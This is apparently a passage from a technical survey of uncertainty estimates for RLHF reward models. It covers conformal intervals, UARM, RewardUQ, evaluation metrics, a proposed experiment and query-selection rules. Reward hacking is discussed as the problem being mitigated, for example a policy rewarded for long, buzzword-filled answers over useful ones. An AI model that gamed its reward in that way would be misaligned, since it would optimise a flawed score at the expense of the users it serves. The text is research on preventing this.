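Other recent reward models learn a distribution during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final-layer weights as random to represent epistemic uncertainty and a response's internal representation as random to represent aleatoric uncertainty.

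The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) gives each response a score and a confidence output. For a pair of responses, the margin between the scores sets the average of a distribution over the preference probability, and the two confidence outputs set how narrow that distribution is. Two pairs with a margin of 2 can therefore have different uncertainties, as in the Laplace example.

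However, the confidence outputs are less closely connected to the training data. The model's prompt contains N example comparisons that show the kind of preference it should follow. Hong and colleagues prove that if the model could set its outputs freely for each labeled pair, the best total confidence would be 2 + N/λ, where λ is now the strength of a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. With λ = 1, that total is 6 for four examples and 18 for sixteen, regardless of how well the training data cover the question's topic.

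## What can conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction can guarantee that its intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate. It measures a trained model's errors on held-out data and makes the intervals just wide enough to achieve that rate. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model gets wider intervals. Ensembles and Laplace approximations produce standard deviations without such a guarantee, so the true value may lie within two standard deviations less often than a normal distribution implies.

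Conformal prediction needs true values to compare predictions with, but nobody observes the true reward margin between two responses. Most applications to reward models therefore use data in which people rated each response on a scale, such as one for helpfulness. Ratings also fix the added constant that comparisons between responses leave undetermined.

### An interval from 19 errors

Split conformal prediction is the most common version. For a reward model that predicts ratings, with a miss rate of 10%, it takes four steps:

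1. Set aside 19 rated responses that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. Compute the absolute error of each prediction and sort the errors. Suppose the three largest are 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3.
3. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. The result is 18, and the 18th smallest error is 1.4.
4. Give each new response an interval of 1.4 either side of its predicted rating. A prediction of 3.2 gets the interval from 1.8 to 4.6.

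Including the new response's error, there are 20 errors. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 responses is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. The interval contains the true rating if the new error falls in the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

### Average coverage and coverage for each response

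The 90% is an average over all responses. Suppose nine tenths of the responses are on familiar topics, where the intervals contain the true rating 95% of the time. Coverage on the remaining tenth could be as low as 45%, and the average would still be 90%. Every interval in the example is 2.8 wide, so the width doesn't show which responses are in the unreliable tenth.

Coverage for each input is a stronger property, which requires each response's interval to contain 90% of the ratings that people would give that response. The intervals would then have to widen wherever the model's errors are large. If they were also as narrow as possible, a narrow interval would show that the response's rating is predictable. With average coverage alone, a narrow interval may be one of those that fail to contain the rating.

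*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every input from a finite sample unless its intervals are infinitely wide. Methods can only approximate this guarantee. Even so, researchers often interpret width as a sign of reliability. For example, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds conformal intervals around language models' ratings of text and recommends treating a wide interval as a warning.

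### Conformal intervals for reward scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method that gives each response an interval whose width depends on the response. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating instead of one number. For the 90% quantile, for example, the training loss is 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. The average loss is lowest when the prediction exceeds 90% of ratings. The predicted median is the response's score.

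Suppose the model predicts quantiles of 1, 2.5, 3, 3.4 and 5 for a response. These form four segments, each with about a quarter of the probability. The shortest single segment runs from 3 to 3.4, the shortest two neighboring segments from 2.5 to 3.4, and the shortest three from 1 to 3.4. The conformity score is the number of segments needed to include the actual rating, so a rating of 2.8 scores 2 and a rating of 4 scores 4. UARM computes this score for every response in the calibration set and finds the 90% cutoff as in step 3 above. If the cutoff is 3, the interval for each new response is its own shortest run of three segments.

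Average coverage follows from exchangeability, as before. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every response as the data grow, provided that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. But this assumption removes the epistemic uncertainty. Once the predicted quantiles for a response match the true ones, the width of its interval reflects only how much raters differ. The proof also allows the quantiles to be wrong for a shrinking fraction of responses, which could include those on rare topics.

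The team tested UARM on the HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. Each method ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty, and the team measured prediction quality on the more certain half. R² is the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain. Dropout estimates uncertainty by running one model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

| Method | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | UltraFeedback, mean squared error |
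|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.949 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 | 1.345 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 | 1.150 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.678 | 0.905 | 0.523 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.432 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.383 |

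UARM did best on every dataset, but R² exaggerates its lead over the ensemble on UltraFeedback. Each method selects a different half of the responses, and for the same squared error, R² is lower when the ratings in that half vary less. The variance of the ratings works out to about 1.3 in the ensemble's half and 1.9 in UARM's. UARM's squared error was 19% lower than the ensemble's. Part of that difference may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, since the methods differ in both.

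Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but they report only offline tests of rating prediction. They don't train a policy in any of these experiments, and they list training with UARM as future work.

### One doubtful score in a group of four

The case for using UARM in training rests on an example. A policy writes four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gives a score of 8 to a concise, useful response and 20 to a long one full of bold text and buzzwords. The mean of the four scores is 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. Training would then make the useful response less likely.

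UARM shrinks the advantages of uncertain responses, unlike methods that subtract a penalty from their scores. It treats the variance of the group's scores, which is one way to express ranking spread, as a mixture of real quality differences and noise:

noise variance of response i = (interval width / 1.645)²

signal variance = variance of the group's scores − average noise variance

new advantage = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of i) × (score − mean) / √(signal variance).

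The constant 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and applies to 90% intervals. UARM sets the result of the subtraction to 0 if it is negative, and always adds a small constant to the signal variance.

The scores in the example group have a variance of about 44. If the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others, the average is 25.75 and the signal variance is about 18. The long response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the mean is still 9 and the formula divides by a smaller standard deviation. Leaving out the long response's score would lower the mean to 5.3 and make the useful response's advantage positive.

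*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If three sound responses score 0 and an outlier scores higher, GRPO gives each sound response an advantage of −0.58, and reducing the outlier's advantage afterwards leaves theirs unchanged. The paper's method gives doubtful scores less weight when computing the group's center, which also reduces the outlier's effect on the other responses.

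UARM's noise estimate is also too large if the noise is normally distributed. Dividing half the interval's width by 1.645 would give the standard deviation, but UARM divides the full width, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If the long response's noise variance were 200, the average noise variance would exceed 44 and the signal variance would be almost 0. All four advantages would then shrink to almost 0, including those of the responses that the model scored reliably.

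The subtraction also removes the wrong quantity when raters disagree. UARM's interval describes how ratings scatter around the predicted median, but the group's variance comes from the medians. If a model predicted every median exactly, its scores would contain no noise, however much the raters differed, so subtracting their disagreement would remove real differences in quality. In the earlier variance identity, the part of the spread that does not reflect quality is instead the disagreement between plausible reward models.

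### Sets of answers instead of scores

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds conformal sets of answers. When the policy's probabilities are available, an answer enters the set if the policy gives it a high enough probability. Otherwise, the method samples several answers and favors those that occur often or resemble the most common one. Chen and colleagues used 100 calibration examples per dataset and built sets with 50% and 80% coverage. The method weights each training comparison according to which sets its two answers belong to.

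These sets measure how typical an answer is for the model that wrote it. If a policy nearly always answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, that wrong answer counts as reliable. The method therefore estimates a kind of policy uncertainty, without using reward scores.

Using the weights in training raised the average quality score given by GPT-4o by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 across three language models, three datasets and two training methods. The weights also did better than ones based on a judge's stated confidence. This is evidence that typical answers make more useful training comparisons, but it does not show whether the reward model's scores are accurate.

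### When the policy changes

Exchangeability fails when someone uses the scores to choose responses. Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the reward model has an independent 5% chance of overrating each one by more than the interval allows. Best-of-n sampling picks the most overrated response. The interval for that response misses with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though the policy and reward model haven't changed since calibration.

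Training a policy adds a second change, because the new policy produces responses unlike those in the calibration set. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that conformal sets can describe a policy fixed in advance, but that the guarantee no longer holds if the sets are used to select a policy, because the choice then depends on the calibration data.

Much smaller changes can reduce coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models on multiple-choice questions with a 90% target. With the same questions and trained models, average coverage was 90.2% when the temperature and numerical precision matched those used during calibration, and 63.9% when they differed. These settings directly affect a language model's answer probabilities, so reward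 models may not show a drop of the same size.

One remedy is to weight the calibration errors. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write a certain response, the error on that response counts three times. According to *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), such weights restore coverage when the input distribution shifts and the ratios are known. The weights have to take the response into account. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that weighting by question alone changes nothing if the model's behavior changes but the questions don't.

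Developers can compute the ratios for their own policies, but the ratios quickly become extreme. If the new policy makes each of a response's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000, and that one response dominates the calibration set. Weighting also can't account for types of response that the old policy never produced. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calls weighting fundamentally limited for inputs as complex as prompts.

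Prinster and colleagues avoid extreme ratios by starting from a policy known to be safe and capping how much more likely the new policy can make any response. They then raise the cap as far as the weighted calibration data allow. Without this control, more than 80% of the sequences in one of their experiments became invalid during optimization, while the controlled policies stayed near the chosen risk level. Their guarantee still holds only on average over prompts.

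The alternative is to recalibrate during training. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample for each problem, and recomputes the thresholds every 50 training steps with answers from the current policy. Coverage never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below its target. But a program checked those answers, whereas a reward model for human preferences would need new ratings from people each time. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels, because it calibrates limits on policy updates from the policy's own probabilities. Its bound on the miss rate includes extra terms that grow as the policy drifts.

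In the UARM comparison, UARM did better than both weighted and adaptive conformal prediction. But the test responses came from the same datasets as the training data, so the comparison did not test how well those two methods handle a change of policy.

### Recorded ratings and mixed uncertainty

Even with exchangeable data, the coverage guarantee applies only to the ratings annotators recorded. If hurried annotators add a point to every long answer, they do so in the calibration set as well. The intervals will contain 90% of the inflated ratings, and no conformal check on those data can reveal the bias.

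For comparisons, *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first builds conformal sets of observed choices, then derives intervals for reward margins from them. Suppose the intervals should miss the true margin at most 20% of the time, and the sets miss the observed choice at most 2% of the time. If the set for a pair contains only "the first response wins", the interval includes every margin that gives this outcome a probability of at least 90%, which means margins of 2.2 or more. If the set contains both outcomes, the interval includes every possible margin. The 20% limit also requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. If the model's probabilities are off by one percentage point on average, the limit rises to 30%.

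Conformal intervals also combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explains that the method works with each prediction's total error, which already mixes the two. A wide interval therefore does not show whether more labels would help.

The interval may be narrow even where data are scarce. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) examines a standard method that, like UARM, starts from predicted quantiles. In a simulation, the method's intervals missed the true value too often where epistemic uncertainty was high and too rarely where it was low. A model can predict closely spaced quantiles for a topic absent from its training data, and calibration on mostly familiar topics will not correct them.

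Some methods therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty separately and calibrate afterwards. CLEAR adds a multiple of the estimated noise to a multiple of the disagreement in an ensemble, and chooses both multiples on held-out data. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) first widens each interval to include the predictions of many plausible models, then applies the conformal correction. It can divide the final width into parts due to noise, epistemic uncertainty and the correction. In both methods, the information about missing data comes from varying the model, and conformal prediction only adjusts the width of the intervals.

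### Calibrating ranking spread

The same procedure would work with ranking spread in place of the ensemble. Let s(x) be the spread for prompt x, plus a small constant so that it is never 0. The procedure divides each calibration error by s(x) for its prompt and sets q to the 18th smallest of 19 such ratios. The interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus q × s(x). With exchangeable data, it contains the true rating at least 90% of the time on average.

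However, q is the same for every prompt, so ranking prompts by interval width gives the same order as ranking them by spread. In the earlier counterexamples, plausible reward models agreed completely on a prompt with a range of 4 but ranked the responses in opposite orders on a prompt with a range of 0.2. If s(x) is the range and q is 0.5, the intervals extend 2 points either side of the prediction on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. On average, excess coverage on prompts like the first would make up for misses on prompts like the second. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern with time series. Calibration restored average coverage for every score it tried, but which kind of uncertainty the widths tracked depended on the underlying predictor.

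Spread is also a single number per prompt, so all four responses in UARM's example would get intervals of the same width. The method therefore could not give the doubtful response less weight than the others.

The coverage guarantee would also hold if s(x) were the length of the prompt or a random positive number. It would even hold for 1/s(x), which would give the widest intervals to the prompts with the narrowest spread. Therefore, 90% coverage cannot show whether a wide spread means the reward model is certain or uncertain.

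## How can one test whether spread tracks uncertainty?

To test whether ranking spread measures epistemic uncertainty, researchers need to know which of a reward model's errors come from missing data. Most standard tests do not separate those errors from the ones that arise because people disagree.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar predicted probabilities into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates across bins, weighted by bin size. Suppose a reward model predicts that 600 responses have an average 70% chance of winning their comparisons, and 65% win. It predicts an average 90% chance for another 400, and 80% win. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

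*RewardUQ* adds a measure for intervals, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). The intervals around two responses' scores imply an upper bound on the chance that people choose the first response. EBCE counts only how far the actual win rate exceeds this bound. If the average bound in a bin is 80%, a win rate of 85% gives an error of 5 percentage points, while a win rate of 75% gives no error.

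An uninformative reward model can score perfectly on both measures. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of 0. A model whose bounds are always 0% and 100% has an EBCE of 0. Calibration can therefore reveal misleading probabilities, but it cannot show that an estimate distinguishes well-understood prompts from poorly understood ones. Neither measure applies directly to ranking spread, because a spread, such as a range of 3, is not a probability.

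### Errors on held-out comparisons

Researchers can also check whether an uncertainty signal is high on the comparisons that a reward model predicts badly. If the model predicts that a fraction p of people will choose the first response, and the true fraction is q, then

expected squared error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the aleatoric part. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls the rest the regret, the error beyond that of the best possible predictor. It points out that common measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as the variance across plausible models, are estimates of regret.

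| Pair | Predicted p | True q | Disagreement | Regret | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky, paragraph or list | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Marine salvage | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Familiar topic, clear favorite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

In these invented pairs, the smaller the margin, the larger the error. A small margin would therefore pass the test perfectly, even though the salvage pair is the only one where the model has anything left to learn.

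Measuring accuracy on the most confident half of pairs has the same weakness. Pan and colleagues used this kind of test for UARM. Discarding near-ties raises accuracy whether the model lacks data or people disagree. A well-calibrated model is most often right on the pairs with the largest margins, so the margin should do well on this test.

Paplhám and colleagues prove how the best signal depends on the goal. Someone who wants to keep as many predictions as possible, while limiting both the total error and the regret, should discard those with the highest values of

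(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty,

where λ lies between ½ and 1. If only the total error matters, λ is ½ and the two kinds of uncertainty count equally. If only regret matters, λ is 1.

They then ranked 14 uncertainty methods on image datasets with several human labels per image. On a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, the rankings by total error and by regret had a correlation of 0.96. On one set of tree images, the correlation was only 0.25 for networks trained on the full distribution of labels. Those networks' remaining error came mostly from disagreement among the annotators. Preference data may be more like the tree images. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per pair.

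Active learning is also an unreliable test, because correcting a large error on one unusual image does little to improve predictions on the rest of the dataset. Paplhám and colleagues chose which images to label by the current model's true regret, which a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would match. Across one collection of datasets, the median result was 0.2% or 4.0% worse than random selection, depending on how they labeled the training images. On a dataset of faces, it was 2.8% or 7.5% better. Choosing images by simpler signals, such as entropy, generally produced more useful labels on both.

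Conversely, a signal can select useful labels without measuring epistemic uncertainty. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) tested selection rules on tabular data. In one setting, choosing examples with small margins beat BALD, a rule based on disagreement among plausible models, in 41 out of 41 comparisons. Small margins are therefore a good selection rule for such data, but this result doesn't show that they indicate epistemic uncertainty.

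### Unfamiliar topics and known answers

Another approach is to change the data in a way that should change the uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURM, a reward model that predicts a mean score and standard deviation for each response. PURM estimates uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other responses.

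The first test was to reverse a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. An ensemble of five reward models did not show this pattern. But random reversals mainly add aleatoric uncertainty, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty need not show it either.

They then compared ordinary chat with mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar material, while the ensemble's was about the same everywhere. However, a reward model may judge arithmetic well even if its training comparisons never covered it. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common each input is in the familiar and unfamiliar data, not on whether the model's predictions are right.

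PURM's uncertainty estimate also depends partly on how far apart the scores are. If two responses have the same standard deviation σ and mean scores that differ by d, their overlap is e^(−d²/(8σ²)). With σ = 1, the overlap is 0.88 for scores 1 point apart and 0.14 for scores 4 points apart. PURM's estimate may have been higher for unfamiliar text partly because the mean scores were closer together there. That would give some support to treating a narrow spread as a sign of uncertainty. But Sun and colleagues averaged the overlap over responses to different prompts, so the average also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

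Synthetic labels, like those Gleave and Irving used for ensembles, allow a more exact test because researchers then know the regret on every comparison.

Researchers can also check margins directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for rewards and a statistical test of whether the true margin between two answers is zero. Its theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a simulation, researchers can count how often such intervals contain the true value. A margin test compares the estimated margin with its standard error, which ranking spread does not supply.

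Synthetic labels leave out the biases of human annotators, and a neural network may learn another network's preferences more easily than people's. A signal that works on synthetic data therefore still needs testing with people, though if it fails there, it is unlikely to work on real preferences.

### Adding labels and retraining

Paplhám and colleagues note that, besides missing data, regret includes errors from the limits of the network and from imperfect training, which more labels might not fix. The most direct test is to collect more comparisons on one topic, retrain the reward model and see what changes. Epistemic uncertainty about the topic should shrink, while the disagreement among people stays.

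In the earlier example, a rare feature has a weight of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2 across plausible models. Annotators now label 400 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in this feature. The starting information about the weight is 1/2² = 0.25, and each label adds p(1 − p). If the true margin is 2, then p is 0.88 and the total information rises to about 42, so the standard deviation falls to 1/√42, or about 0.15. The table assumes that the new estimate equals the true margin.

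| What people turn out to prefer | Margin before | Margin after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for more of the feature | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Mild preference for more of the feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| No preference | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation falls by more than 90% in every row. The margin quadruples, stays the same or disappears, depending on what people prefer. A larger margin may be the most common result in practice, because of penalties on large weights. It would also fit the experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which reward models with more relevant data had wider spreads.

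Researchers running this test need to score the same responses before and after training on the extra labels, since new samples could change the spread on their own. They also need a comparison model that trains for just as long on extra labels about other topics, because longer training alone might make an ensemble's members agree more. They should measure the regret itself, since the members could come to agree on a mistake.

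### The *RewardUQ* comparison

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tested four ways of estimating uncertainty on the same data:

- An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight sets of LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer.
- Dropout in a DPO-trained policy, with 20 random patterns of switched-off features. The variation in the policy's implicit reward is the uncertainty.
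- A Bayesian linear head, which is a last-layer Laplace approximation.

The team trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Skywork's developers had already tuned those reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The team tested the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation.

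They chose settings such as the learning rate on UltraFeedback, excluding any with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01. The final test used RewardBench. The team counted a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two responses' scores did not overlap, and summarized each model with a ranking score:

ranking score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Here w is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, CT is the share it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with CT at 50% and CF at 5%. Its ranking score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or 0.46. The table compares it with two invented models whose intervals have no width, so every prediction is confident.

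| Model | Correct (w) | CT | CF | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 80% | 50% | 5% | 0.46 |
| No intervals | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| No intervals, more accurate | 85% | 85% | 15% | 0.50 |

At equal accuracy, useful intervals raise the ranking score by 0.06. Increasing accuracy by 5 percentage points raises it by 0.10, even without an uncertainty estimate. A high ranking score can therefore come from a more accurate reward model rather than better uncertainty estimates.

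The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model also affected the score greatly. Models that began as Skywork reward models ranked more pairs correctly and made more confident correct predictions. Some of their advantage must come from accuracy, because the score depends partly on it.

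Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Calibration differed little between the methods. ECE was usually below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, although the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*RewardUQ* does not test margin-based signals, though its ranking score would make this easy. If every response had an interval extending 1 point either side of its score, two intervals would be separate exactly when the margin between their scores exceeded 2, so the confident predictions would be those with large margins. Comparing this rule's ranking score with those of the other methods would show how much they add to it. The team also trained no policies with their uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to study the estimates separately from the effects of reinforcement learning.

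### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to compare ranking spread with ensemble disagreement, a Laplace approximation or conformal interval widths on the same data. A few studies compare or combine related signals.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's margin, the difference between its scores for two responses, shows where annotators disagree. They trained the model to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, using combined labels from several annotators. The margin averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better response, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The margin therefore partly identified ties but gave little sign of serious disagreement.

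They also built reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. These separated disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. This is a direct comparison with a single model's margins, but it concerns aleatoric uncertainty.

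*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a distance to measure epistemic uncertainty. Its reward model, trained on 6,766 pairs, divides each raw margin by a number u that grows with this distance, so a raw margin of 2 becomes 1.43 when u is 1.4. The researchers grouped pairs by reward difference and found that u was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the dataset used for training. This suggests that u contains information the margin lacks.

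On one benchmark, RM-Bench, they then sent the 44% of pairs with the highest u to the language model DeepSeek-R1 for a second judgment. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They did not try sending the pairs with the smallest margins, so it is unknown whether choosing pairs by u works better than choosing them by margin.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used one model's entropy and the disagreement among an ensemble to train a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. It found that the two signals complemented each other. But entropy describes the prediction for one step, not the variation among sampled responses.

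For now, the verdict on ranking spread rests on the mathematics and on indirect evidence of this kind.

### A protocol for the missing experiment

An experiment could settle the matter with about 91,000 human judgments, roughly the number in the training set that Gleave and Irving used. One possible design has seven steps:

1. **Vary the data at random.** Choose 100 topics and randomly assign 25 of them to each of four levels of coverage: 0, 50, 200 or 1,000 training comparisons per topic. This takes 31,250 comparisons. Random assignment prevents difficult or divisive topics from also being the ones with the least data.
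2. **Fix the responses.** Write 20 test prompts per topic and sample eight responses to each from one policy at one temperature. Use these 16,000 responses throughout.
3. **Measure the regret.** Pick two random pairs of responses per prompt and ask 10 people to judge each pair, for a total of 40,000 judgments. If a fraction f chooses the first response, estimate the regret as (p − f)² − f(1 − f)/9. The subtraction removes the average effect of having only 10 judges. For a prediction of 0.9 and a 6–4 split, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.027, or about 0.063.
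4. **Compute the signals.** From one reward model, take the range, standard deviation and top-two gap of the eight scores, along with the margin of each judged pair. Compare them with the disagreement about margins among 10 separately trained models, the Laplace standard deviation of the margin and the width of a conformal interval. The conformal method would need some additional ratings.
5. **Control for diversity and scale.** Measure how different the eight responses are with a separate text-embedding model, and record their differences in length. Calculate how well each signal predicts regret among prompts with similarly varied responses. To put different reward models on a common scale, divide each one's scores by the standard deviation of its margins on a fixed set of other prompts. Repeat the analysis at a second temperature.
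6. **Choose the direction in advance.** Use 50 topics to decide whether a wide or a narrow spread indicates uncertainty, then test that choice on the other 50. Without this step, supporters of either interpretation could claim whatever correlation appeared.
7. **Add labels and retrain.** Split the topics into two random halves and collect 200 new comparisons per topic, or 20,000 in all. Retrain one copy of the reward model with the new labels for one half and another copy with those for the other half. Each copy then serves as the control for the other. For every topic, calculate how much lower the regret is in the copy that received its labels.

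Correlations across 100 topics would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the experiment could detect a moderate relationship but not a weak one. Prompts on the same topic are not independent, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole topics. A cheaper pilot could replace the annotators with a large reward model, or use the existing labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for the regret measurements.

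Two results together would show that spread tracks uncertainty. First, with response diversity held constant, spread would predict regret on the 50 test topics nearly as well as ensemble disagreement does. A reasonable standard for "nearly as well" is at least 80% of the ensemble's correlation with regret, provided that the ensemble's correlation is clearly above zero. Second, spread measured before the new labels are added would predict how much those labels reduce that regret.

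If spread stops predicting regret once the analysis controls for response diversity, developers could get the same information by measuring diversity directly, without a reward model. If spread predicts regret but not the benefit of new labels, it may still help developers decide which scores to distrust, but not which comparisons to collect.

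## What do wrong uncertainty estimates do to exploration?

Exploration here means choosing which responses to show annotators so that the reward model learns as much as possible from each label. The algorithm selects these responses using its uncertainty estimates, so errors in the estimates affect whether it collects the labels that would correct them.

### Three rules for choosing a pair

Each of the following rules starts with several responses to one prompt and a set of plausible reward models, usually an ensemble.

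The widest-interval rule gives each response's score a lower bound L and an upper bound U. For responses y and y′, the probability that y is preferred to y′ lies between sigmoid(L(y) − U(y′)) and sigmoid(U(y) − L(y′)). The rule picks the pair with the largest gap between these two values.

Double Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model z at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws another model z′ and does the same:

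y = response with the highest r_z(x, y), y′ = response with the highest r_z′(x, y).

If both models favor the same response, it repeats the second draw.

Information-directed selection picks the pair with the largest

variance across z of sigmoid(r_z(x, y) − r_z(x, y′)).

This is the epistemic part of a label's variance. Researchers have called both this rule and the widest-interval rule "infomax".

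Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. The first scores responses A, B, C and D at 3, 2, −1 and −4, and the second scores them at 2, 3, −4 and −1. The table uses the lower and higher of each response's two scores as that response's bounds.

| Pair | Margin, model 1 | Margin, model 2 | Width of probability interval | Variance of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
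| C and D | 3 | −3 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 7 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Double Thompson sampling always picks A and B, since each gets the highest score from one of the models. The other two rules pick C and D. A developer who had only model 1 and chose the pair with the widest spread would pick A and D, although both models score A much higher than D.

When a reward model is used for best-of-n sampling, the order of responses that will never be selected, such as C and D, hardly matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that the variance rule can still choose such pairs for comparison. They had Gemini Nano write 100 candidate responses to each prompt, used a larger reward model to simulate the annotators, and judged each selection rule by the win rate of the resulting best-of-n responses. Double Thompson sampling did better than the variance rule.

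It also needed far fewer queries than Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model and favors responses with high scores. None of the many rules they tried that relied on a single model's scores beat Boltzmann exploration. Ranking spread also relies on a single model's scores, so this is indirect evidence against using it to choose queries.

### Estimates that are too small

Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than response B on average, and the margin between them is normally distributed across plausible reward models with a standard deviation of 1. A random draw then ranks B first 16% of the time, so double Thompson sampling will often compare the two. If the ensemble understates the standard deviation as 0.25, a draw ranks B first only about once in 30,000 times, and the algorithm almost stops checking whether B is better. The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used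 partly guards against this by picking the second response at random after a set number of failed redraws.

The variance rule is less sensitive to the overall scale of the estimates. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, the pairs keep roughly the same order. Uneven errors cause the harm, as in the earlier example where every ensemble member fails to recognize invented citations. Responses with such citations have low variance, so the rule does not query them, and the ensemble never receives the labels that would expose the mistake.

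An overestimate of epistemic uncertainty is easier to correct than an underestimate. The algorithm requests a label for the pair and trains the ensemble on it, and the members' predictions move closer together. This works only if the uncertainty estimate changes with new data.

### Estimates that are too large

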